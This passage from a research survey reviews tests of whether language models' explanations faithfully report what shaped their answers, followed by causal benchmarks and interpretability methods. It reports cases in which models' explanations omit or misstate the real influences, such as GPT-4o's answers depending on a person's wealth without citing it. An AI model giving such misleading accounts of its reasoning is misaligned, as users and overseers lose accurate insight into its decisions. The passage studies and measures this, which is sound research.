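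In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements, the other checks the oven, and the question is which of them is incompetent. The table gives each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | Cited | GPT-4o: effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
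| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's answers depend strongly on the men's wealth, but its explanations never mention it. They always mention what the men were doing, which hardly affects the answers. GPT-4o's score is −0.34. Both GPT models usually answer that the question cannot be decided, and their explanations give its ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was still just as ambiguous. The researchers suspect that the cause is safety training, which discourages answers about social groups.

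GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 on this question even though its explanations almost never mention the second most influential concept. A correlation over three concepts can be high despite this omission, so the individual rows are more informative than the score.

On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The scores are very uncertain (on the social bias questions, 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so they don't reliably rank the models. On one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

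This test covers only concepts that appear on the list. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the search for others. A language model reads roughly 30 applications and proposes concepts that might influence a decision. The method then generates two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without. A concept counts as an unstated influence if it reliably shifts decisions and appears in the tested model's reasoning in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flips. In a test with 2,500 loan applications, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4 percent of the flipped cases. Across seven models, Arcuschin and colleagues also found unstated effects of Spanish fluency and of formal writing, which earlier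 manual studies had not looked for.

### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

An explanation can omit an influence and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much it helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. The observer, another language model, predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

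$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For instance, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain over 7,000 pairs of questions ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that change one concept at a time because such tests can miss combined effects, such as service mattering only when the food is good. For related questions, they use existing records, such as those of patients or employees, that differ in at most two features. These conditions are unusually favourable for matching because a record consists entirely of listed features, so two records can't differ in unlisted ways as two diners' reviews can.

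The explanations also contain information specific to the model that wrote them. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But roughly 6 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not actively intervening. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

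### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

A user can also ask a language model for a counterfactual, such as the smallest edit to a review that would have made the model answer "two stars" instead of "four". The user can then check the claim by giving the model the edited text. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used such consistency checks early on and found that the results depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

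Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, applied the check to seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to revise an arithmetic problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would become 25. It changed a starting weight from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when solving the revised problem. On such problems, most models reached the intended answer in fewer than one case in ten. The rate rose considerably when the earlier conversation, including the intended answer, was still in the context, so the check may partly measure copying in that setting.

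Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. When models were first asked to identify their key reasons, their edits were smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important. However, these edits changed the answer less often, so they were less accurate as explanations.

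Requiring only that a counterfactual change the model's answer is a weak test, since replacing an entire positive review with a negative one would pass. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses descriptions with numerical features, where the smallest sufficient change can be calculated. Frontier models' counterfactuals nearly always changed the answer but went much further than necessary. A patient told that a blood pressure of 110 would have meant "low risk" learns little if 135 would have been enough. When the prompt asked for a minimal change, more of the counterfactuals failed to change the answer.

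### Training models to name what changed their answers

Recent models still often fail to report what influenced their answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions together with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to state what their answer relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1 to 31 percent of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55 percent, but it also claimed to have relied on 23 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. It was therefore right about 55 percent of the influential suggestions and 77 percent of the others, an average of 66 percent. No model scored higher, and guessing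 would score 50 percent.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that when models explain decisions about halting a deployment, they often omit factors that changed the decision and mention factors that didn't. Changing how a report was framed flipped between half and four-fifths of selected decisions by GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but their explanations acknowledged the framing in only 20 to 68 percent of cases. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned a raised probability in more than 90 percent of its explanations but changed its decision in 30 percent of cases. Part of the difference may be that numbers are easier to name than framing.

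*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of this kind suit language models badly, because the same prompt can produce different answers and small changes in wording can affect them. Repeated sampling, such as the 50 answers per question in *Walk the Talk?* and the four repeats here, addresses the first problem but does not show whether a rewritten question changed the answer because the concept changed or because the phrasing did.

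Zhou and colleagues also trained four open models on their own counterfactual behaviour. They kept each model's reasoning and answer and replaced only the closing statement. The new statement named the suggestion if removing the suggestion would have changed the answer, and otherwise named nothing. The models' average success rates rose from 49–80 percent to 85–90 percent. The training signal is similar to a causal proxy's, but it trains the model to describe the dependence in words rather than to predict new scores.

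A skill that a model learns in one setting may not carry over to another. When one model was trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its acknowledgment rate reached 74 percent there but stayed at 50 percent in its final answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar gap. They inserted single words into questions and trained two small models to predict which insertions would flip the models' own decisions. The models learned to do this but still left the words out of their explanations. Rewarding them for mentioning an insertion exactly when it had changed the decision raised the correlation between a word's influence and its mention from near zero to as much as 0.66. This skill carried over to new datasets, but it transferred weakly or not at all from inserted words to hints about a user's opinion.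 In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at acknowledging other sources, such as retrieved passages and tool results.

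## What edited texts fail to hold fixed

Effect errors on CEBaB are calculated as if a crowdworker's edit were the review that the same diner would have written had the concept been different. If the edit is wrong, a method that accurately predicts the model's response to it may still mispredict the response to the review the diner would have written.

### Two editors, two texts

CEBaB contains 176 pairs of edited texts written from the same review and the same instruction. In 132 of these pairs, both texts have a majority star rating. Abraham and colleagues found that the two ratings differ by at most one star in most of these pairs, and concluded that editing adds some noise but has no major impact on the rating.

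When the ratings of two edits differ by a star, the choice of editor matters about as much as the concept. Changing the ambiance from negative to positive raises readers' ratings by 0.93 stars on average, and the same change for noise raises them by 0.72. The readers' average scores differ less than their majority ratings, because one reader's vote can move a majority from three stars to four. The other 44 pairs each include a text on which readers reached no majority, so those pairs may be less consistent.

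This noise means that even a perfect explanation would have an effect error above zero. A method that predicted the average effect over all the reviews that might have followed from the same dinner would still miss the effect of the single edit in the test set. Running the target model on both edits in each of the 176 pairs would roughly estimate the lowest achievable error. The proxies' L2 distance of 0.45 for BERT would be easier to judge against that estimate than against zero.

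Agreement between two editors can't reveal a mistake they both make. Workers were told to leave everything else unchanged. One edited review calls a Sunday jazz brunch "a wonderful way to spend an early Sunday afternoon", but says the only bad spot was "the horrid service". It has four stars, while the version with great service has five. A diner who had really had horrid service might have left out the compliment, but a second worker with the same instruction would probably keep it too.

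### What it means for the food to be unknown

Some workers had to hide the opinion on a concept instead of reversing it. In one pair, a two-star review complains about disgusting food and foul bread but praises the staff. After the edit removes the food complaints, the review reads "Every request was honored and very friendly staff" and gets five stars.

The diner always eats something but may not write about it, so the food concept must stand for the opinion expressed in the review. Setting it to "unknown" means that the diner doesn't write about the food.

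A request to make the food negative is more ambiguous. It could mean that the lobster was terrible, which might make the diner describe the whole evening more negatively. It could also mean that the diner calls the lobster terrible but writes everything else as before. The workers' instruction fits the second reading, but a restaurant owner who wants to know how better cooking would affect the ratings needs the first.

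### Should a louder room also worsen the ambiance?

The restaurant graph has no arrow from noise to ambiance, so an edit that makes the room louder should leave "excellent decor" unchanged. If loud rooms actually spoil the ambiance, the edit measures only the direct effect of noise.

Suppose that a complaint about noise lowers a model's rating by 0.5 stars, a complaint about the ambiance lowers it by 1.0, and a louder room leads 40 percent of diners to complain about the ambiance as well. If the two effects add up, then

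$$\text{direct} = -0.5, \qquad \text{total} = -0.5 + 0.4 \times (-1.0) = -0.9$$

On CEBaB, a method that predicted −0.9 would be scored as 0.4 stars off, even though it would correctly predict what happens when a restaurant turns up the music. A developer who wants to know whether the classifier reacts to words about noise would want −0.5, the direct effect. A proxy trained on the human edits learns the direct effect because the edits contain no other effect.

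The diner's overall verdict may be another mediator. Gat and colleagues leave open whether the review shapes the star rating or the rating shapes the review. If diners settle on a verdict before writing, bad service affects the text partly through that verdict, and the compliment to the jazz brunch should have changed too.

### Corrections nobody asked for

Language models that rewrite texts create a different problem by changing things they were told to leave alone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and stand in for human judgement during training. In its experiments, GPT-4o was told to change only one attribute of a text, but it nearly always corrected the typos too.

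One experiment measured the error caused by unintended edits, using an attribute that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typos were added only to reviews that do. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite still had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites suggests that the vowel has no effect.

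With $x$ for the original, $x_1$ for the rewrite, $x_2$ for the rewrite of the rewrite and $R$ for the reward model's score, the two estimates are

$$R(x) - R(x_1) = -2.0, \qquad R(x_2) - R(x_1) = 0$$

As the share of misspelled words rose, the first estimate's error grew, while the second's stayed near zero on average. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

The proof that this works assumes that the unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. Correcting typos plausibly meets both assumptions. But a rewriter might also make the last sentence gloomier when it makes the service bad, and more cheerful when it makes the service good. The second rewrite would then reverse the unwanted change along with the wanted one, so the difference between the two rewrites would still contain both.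 Because the method compares two cleaned-up versions of a review, it is also better suited to estimating average effects than to explaining one messy review.

### Why the random choices matter

Even a rewriter that made only the requested changes could not establish which text would have been written, because writing involves chance. Suppose a language model ends a review with "poor" or "awful", each half the time, whether its prompt describes a loud room or a quiet one. It might choose the word by flipping a coin, with heads meaning "poor" under both prompts. With the same flip, a review that ended in "poor" would also have ended in "poor" under the other prompt. Or the model might swap the meaning of heads and tails when the prompt changes, so that the review would have ended in "awful". Both mechanisms produce each word half the time under each prompt, so no number of generated reviews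 could distinguish them.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make this point in general terms and then commit to one mechanism. Their model picks the next word by adding a random number $U_w$ to each candidate's raw score $z_w$ and taking the highest total:

$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_w\,(z_w + U_w)$$

If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the usual softmax probabilities exactly. For an existing text, the researchers sample random numbers that would have made the original model choose each word, then reuse them when an altered version of the model generates the text again. They justify the mechanism by its simplicity and its long use in research on decision-making. In tests on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, changes meant to be targeted had side effects. For example, altering how a model handled gender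 also changed unrelated continuations.

Nobody can recover the chance influences on a real diner's review. *LIBERTy* avoids the difficulty by inventing the world that the texts come from.

### Texts from a written-down world

The benchmark has three datasets: interviews with nurses who may face violence at work, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. For each, the researchers wrote a structural causal model with at least eight variables, including the label to be predicted. To create a text, they draw concept values from the model's equations and record the random number that enters each equation. They also draw two outside factors, a persona (such as a career motivation and a family anecdote) and a template that outlines the text. GPT-4o then writes the text from the concept values, persona and template, without seeing the causal graph.

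GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. With random sampling, changing one concept often produced an entirely new story. Temperature zero alone would give one rather generic text for each combination of concept values, but the personas and templates restore some variety.

A structural counterfactual follows Pearl's three steps. Abduction identifies the outside factors behind the original text, which the researchers can look up here. Action sets the chosen concept to its new value. Prediction recalculates everything that depends on that concept, and GPT-4o then writes the text again with the same persona and template.

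One of the published examples is a 41-year-old Black woman with a high-school education, nine years in digital marketing and a low socioeconomic status, which the researchers change to medium. In the graph, status directly affects only volunteering:

$$\text{volunteering} = \text{round}(0.2 \cdot \text{education} + 0.3 \cdot \text{status} + \varepsilon)$$

High school counts as 0, and raising the status from 0 to 1 adds 0.3. That is not enough to make her a volunteer, so no other concept changes.

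Changing the applicant's gender would have wider effects. The table shows these effects for the same applicant, calculated with the benchmark's equations. The values for the equations' random numbers are invented, but they fit her original statement. Black, female, high school and low status are coded as 0, and male, her age group and her years of experience as 1.

| Concept | Sum before rounding | As a woman | As a man |
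|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 (race + age + gender) + 0.00 | 0.40, high school | 0.80, bachelor's |
| Status | 0.45 education + 0.25 age + 0.10 | 0.35, low | 0.80, medium |
| Experience | 0.5 age + 0.3 education + 0.20 | 0.70, 6–10 years | 1.00, 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 education + 0.3 status − 0.35 | −0.35, no | 0.15, no |
| Certificates | 0.15 (education + experience) + 0.00 | 0.15, no | 0.30, no |
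| Quality | 0.3 (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + 0.10 | 0.40, not recommended | 0.70, potential hire |

An editor asked to make the applicant a man would probably change only a word or two. But in this invented world, being a man would also give the applicant a degree and a higher status, and the correct label would rise by one grade. The reference effect includes these further changes, so it is a total effect.

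The texts are less controlled than the concepts. In the published example, GPT-4o replaced a sentence about thriving "despite" a low socioeconomic background with one about a strong work ethic. But the second statement also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement, which the first does not. The graph doesn't connect these claims to her status. A classifier that gives higher scores for leadership would respond to them, and the benchmark would count that response as an effect of status. Temperature zero makes the output repeatable, but a small change in the prompt can still produce a quite different text. No explanation method could predict these incidental changes, so the lowest achievable error is above zero here too.

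Thirteen people checked samples of the texts. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as an original and its counterfactual. They could find or infer 94.2 percent of the concept values overall, but only 84.7 percent for job applicants. If GPT-4o leaves a concept out of both texts, changing that concept may have no real effect on the classifier, even if the equations imply one.

### The ranking on CEBaB turns around

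The researchers tested eight explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 on the generated texts, and only prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The table compares the results with those that Gat and colleagues obtained on CEBaB with one stand-in per explanation. The two studies used different encoders and language models, so only the rankings are comparable. Lower error and higher order-faithfulness are better.

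| Source of the stand-in | CEBaB, error | LIBERTy, error | LIBERTy, order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match on concept labels | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Generated texts did best on CEBaB but came last of the four on the new benchmark. The encoder trained on the label came first there, although it had done no better than a random candidate on CEBaB. Only erasing a concept from the hidden states had a higher error than generated texts, at 0.65, and the researchers could test that method only on the symptom posts.

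*LIBERTy* attributes the reversal to how people wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals. Crowdworkers and language models make similar small edits, so their counterfactuals agree. On this view, CEBaB measures how well a model imitates human editing. Matched texts, by contrast, come from the same process as the structural counterfactuals.

The first half of this explanation is plausible, but the results don't fully support the second. Matching on labels also ignores the consequences of a change, since it looks for a text in which all the other concepts stay the same, and it still does better than generation. The symptom posts fit the explanation even less well. Headache is the only symptom that depends on other symptoms, so a small edit should usually get the concepts right, but generated texts do worst on these posts, with an error of 0.67.

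Style may account for part of the gap. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the pool of candidates for matching, while Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the generated stand-ins. Matching also averages over three texts, which lowers the error of most methods. The prompt was probably a minor factor. The researchers chose one that names the mediators and confounders, and describe it as the best of four. But in their comparison on job applications, its error was 0.57, against 0.54 for a prompt that lists all the concepts without their causal roles. For GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, however, generation has the lowest error of all the methods, 0.43 against 0.50 for the trained encoder.

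The trained encoder's success is hard to explain. It is a DeBERTa trained to predict the label, so it should place texts with the same label close together. Its matches would then tend to get the same rating as the original, making the estimated effects too small. That could be why it failed on CEBaB, but there is little sign of the problem here. Some of its lead comes from its resemblance to the models it explains. Its error is 0.16 when it explains a DeBERTa classifier trained for the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o.

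The order-faithfulness of 0.49 for generated texts is hard to interpret because the benchmark includes no random baseline. Without ties, random guessing would get the sign of a difference right half the time, but Llama scores only 0.10 on the symptom posts, which is too low for guessing alone to explain. Ties are a more likely cause. If Llama gives two generated texts identical scores, the predicted difference is zero, which matches neither a rise nor a fall. With many ties, random guessing would no longer score 0.5.

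Ranking whole concepts by their average importance gave similar results. The researchers listed the three most important concepts in three cases, one from each dataset. Only the trained encoder identified all three in any case, and it did so only for DeBERTa on the symptom posts. For GPT-4o's ratings of applicants, the top three were experience, education and race. The trained encoder and the generated texts both identified experience and education, but the encoder gave age instead of race, and the generated texts gave socioeconomic status.

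Causal proxy models were not among the eight methods, so how well they would do on this test is unknown. The benchmark's training texts include no counterfactuals, so a proxy would have to train on pairs sampled from the 500 texts set aside for explanation methods. However, anyone with the equations could generate as many exact training pairs as they wanted. Training proxies on these pairs would show how much of the proxies' error on CEBaB comes from the crowdworkers' edits.

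### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

The structural counterfactuals also show how strongly each model responds to a concept. The measure is the sum of the absolute changes in a model's class probabilities, averaged over texts. The last row gives the corresponding effect on the correct label in the invented world.

| | Applicants: race | Gender | Age | Nurses: race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
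| DeBERTa | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| T5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Correct label | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

*LIBERTy* reports that Llama and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic concepts, and suggests that their developers trained them to be. The numbers support this only in part. On the nurse dataset, GPT-4o responds more strongly to race than any other model, and more strongly than the correct label does. Llama seems to respond weakly to everything on that dataset. Its sensitivity is between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including the nurse's department, for which the true figure is 1.23. On the applicant dataset, GPT-4o is about as insensitive to certificates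 (0.23) and volunteering (0.25) as it is to gender.

Neither prompted model learned from this world's data, so there is no reason to expect their sensitivities to match its equations. A high sensitivity also does not prove that a model discriminates, because these values are total effects, and changing an applicant's gender can also change the degree in the text. A model that used only education would therefore appear sensitive to gender. Measuring its response to gender itself requires counterfactuals that keep education and the other mediators fixed.

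### A world with no hidden causes

The researchers acknowledge that their causal graphs simplify reality, and that a language model may express concepts differently from people. They argue that an invented world is good enough because an explanation has to be faithful to the model, whatever data the model learned from. That justifies using the measured effects as a reference for these texts, but it doesn't guarantee that the same methods would perform best on real job applications.

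The equations also represent race crudely, as a number from 0 (Black) to 3 (Asian), and each step adds the same amount to the sum that determines education. The researchers chose every concept in advance, so the benchmark can't test whether a method would detect an influence they hadn't listed.

The invented world also favours matching because the researchers draw personas and templates independently of the concepts, so two applicants with different degrees differ in style only by chance. Among real applicants, an expensive school might lead to both more degrees and more polished writing, and matching on education would then also pick up differences in polish. Researchers could test this by making the template depend on an unlisted concept, such as the type of school, and checking whether the trained encoder still performs best.

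## Testing a symbolic model inside the original network

The food slice's position in the hidden-state proxy does not show where BERT itself stores information about food. To study the original network, researchers keep its weights fixed, write a symbolic model of how the network might work, and test whether changing its hidden states has the effects the symbolic model predicts.

### When a symbolic model describes a network

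Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, also use the example of a network that adds three numbers, here single digits, with a symbolic model that stores the intermediate sum $S = x + y$ and outputs $S + z$. A network can get every sum right without working this way. Take an invented one with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = y + z, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

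Suppose an analyst guesses that $h_1$ stores $S$, and tests the guess by swapping $h_1$ in the network and $S$ in the symbolic model.

| Base | Source | Symbolic model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 6 | (4 + 2) + 3 = 9 | 4 + (2 + 3) = 9 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 | 4 + (2 + 3) = 9 |

The two models agree on the first swap only because both inputs have a 2 in the middle. The second swap refutes the guess.

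In its general form, causal abstraction covers more than swaps. Every intervention on the network $N$ must have the same result as the matching intervention on the symbolic model $C$:

$$\tau\bigl(N_{H \leftarrow i}(x)\bigr) = C_{\tau(H \leftarrow i)}\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is a set of hidden units, $i$ is any setting of them, and $\tau$ translates the network's numbers into the symbolic model's values. In practice, researchers test only settings that some real input produces, a restriction that *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as more natural for neural networks.

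Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. It is the share of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$ for which the two models give the same output:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\Bigl[\tau\bigl(N_{H \leftarrow H_s}(b)\bigr) = C_{V \leftarrow V_s}\bigl(\tau(b)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$V$ is the symbolic variable matched to $H$, $n$ is the number of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the invented network, swapping $h_1$ agrees with swapping $S$ only when both inputs have the same middle digit. The swap accuracy is therefore 10 percent, even though the network computes every sum correctly. A network with $h_1 = x + y$ and $h_2 = z$ would score 100 percent.

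Even three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so most studies test a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops statistical guarantees for such tests that stay valid whenever the researcher decides to stop. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that swap accuracy compares only final outputs and ignores the symbolic model's variables, equations and causal graph. Testing more pairs does not remove this limitation. *PLOT* (2026) notes that choosing where to swap does not provide a translation from hidden numbers to the variable's values.

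### Comparing phrases inside BERT

Geiger and colleagues applied this test to two networks, BERT and an LSTM, that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences were artificial, such as "every baker eats no bread", and a program labelled each pair by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and so on up a grammatical tree. On a difficult test set, BERT got 88 percent right and the LSTM got 46 percent.

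To test whether BERT also compared phrases, the researchers wrote a small symbolic model for each phrase in the tree. One model, for example, first computes how the two sentences' objects are related ("stale bread" is more specific than "bread"), then uses that relation to determine the answer. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and, at each candidate location, swapped hidden states for all one million ordered pairs of these examples.

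They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, agreed with the symbolic model. For almost every phrase, they found a sizeable group in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM. The best location for the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence. Probes could recover the same relation from nearly every location tested, but only a few passed the swap test.

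This measure favors the symbolic model. The researchers picked each group after seeing the results, and a group could qualify with just one swap that changed the symbolic model's answer. The two models may have agreed on many of the other swaps because those swaps changed neither model's answer. The partial match also helped motivate training with swaps, because Geiger and colleagues reasoned that BERT might solve the task perfectly if trained to represent these relations fully.

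### Rotating the hidden state before the swap

The early tests swapped whole hidden units, but a network can spread one variable over many units and use each unit for several variables. Another invented adder does store $S = x + y$ and $z$, but mixes them:

$$h_1 = 0.8S - 0.6z, \qquad h_2 = 0.6S + 0.8z, \qquad \text{output} = 0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$$

For the digits 1, 2, 3, the hidden state is (0.6, 4.2) and the output is 6. For 4, 5, 6, the hidden state is (3.6, 10.2) and the output is 15. Replacing $S$ in the first input with its value from the second should give 12, but replacing $h_1$ gives 6.6 and replacing $h_2$ gives 14.4.

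The swap works along the direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, because $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ equals $S$ exactly. The general formula for swapping along one direction of length 1 is

$$h' = h_b + \bigl((h_s - h_b)\cdot v\bigr)\,v$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden states for base and source. Here the two states differ by 6 along $v$, so the new state is (5.4, 7.8) and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) multiply the hidden state by a rotation matrix, swap some of the resulting coordinates and rotate the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix until the network's output after a swap matches the symbolic model's. The network and the symbolic model stay fixed during training.

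The first test used a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. The pairs (A, A) and (B, B) count as alike, and so do (A, B) and (C, D). The symbolic model checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. In the first layer, searching over groups of neurons gave a swap accuracy of 60 percent at best, while a learned rotation reached 100 percent. In the third layer, the rotation did no better than guessing. A rival symbolic model, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50 percent in every layer. These figures come from the best of three training runs and were measured on the swaps used for training, so they may be somewhat too high.

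In a second experiment, a misleading symbolic model got a perfect score. BERT had to judge whether one sentence implied another, in pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". A symbolic model with a variable for "the first word implies the second" reached a swap accuracy of 100 percent in layer 9. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation to split the directions they had found into one part for each word. Swapping a single word's part still gave a swap accuracy of 97 to 98 percent, so BERT was apparently storing the two words separately in that layer rather than the relation between them. The same check failed to split the equality variables of the small network, which suggests that the small network had computed equality.

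An analyst could use the same search on a restaurant-review classifier. As with the hidden-state proxy, the classifier's own output on an edited review would replace the symbolic model's answer. But training would adjust only the rotation, so any direction it found for food would be in the classifier itself.

### Price brackets in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say "yes" if a price lay between two given amounts and "no" otherwise. Alpaca answered 85 percent of the prompts correctly. They tested four symbolic models, each of which solves the task perfectly.

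| Variables in the symbolic model | Swap accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base prompt gives a price of $1.50 and a range from $2 to $6, and the source prompt gives a price of $5 and a range from $3 to $8. The base price is below its lower bound, so the answer is "no". The source price is above its lower bound. If the analyst copies only that fact into the symbolic model's run on the base prompt, the model's output changes to "yes", because the base price is already below its upper bound. The swap succeeds only if Alpaca's answer also changes to "yes".

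The scores in the table come from the best combination of layer and token and the best of three training runs, and the rotation matrix alone has 16.8 million adjustable values, so a high score could more easily arise by chance. Further tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the two boundary models. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and reused it unchanged on the range from $2.51 to $5.51, where the swap accuracy was 0.95. The accuracy was 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the prompt, and also 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

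The search also indicated where the comparison takes place. The boundary variables were easiest to swap in layer 10, shortly after the price, and appeared again at the last token before the answer. Each used only 5 to 10 percent of the hidden state's dimensions.

Alpaca is now an old and small model, but researchers still use the method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, compared techniques for finding a symbolic variable in a language model. Distributed alignment search did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without supervision to split a hidden state into many components, did no better than single neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies distributed alignment search to a Llama model and reports that the model answers questions about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

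### Symbolic models that hold only for some inputs

A swap accuracy of 0.86 could mean that a symbolic model is slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account of such partial faithfulness and shows that many other techniques, including activation steering and removing concepts from hidden states, fit into the same theory.

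A network might also switch between methods. A network that adds three digits could start with the first two when the first digit is even and with the last two when it is odd, so neither order alone would describe it fully. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) assigns each input to the symbolic model that fits it. Inputs that fit none go to a model without intermediate variables, which represents only inputs and outputs and so can't misdescribe the network's inner workings.

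Assigning more inputs to that empty model makes the combination more faithful but less explanatory. The paper therefore also measures strength by counting the inputs assigned to a symbolic model with some internal structure. In tests with GPT-2 small on arithmetic and logic, combinations explained more inputs than single models at every level of faithfulness.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the failed swaps to improve the symbolic model. They divide the inputs into a region where swaps succeed and one where swaps fail, then look for what distinguishes the two. On a small logic task, repeating this procedure recovered the full symbolic model from scratch. For a restaurant review classifier, this might show that a symbolic model works for short reviews but fails for sarcastic ones, a difference that an average over all reviews would hide.

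### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A swap along a learned direction can produce the right output through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

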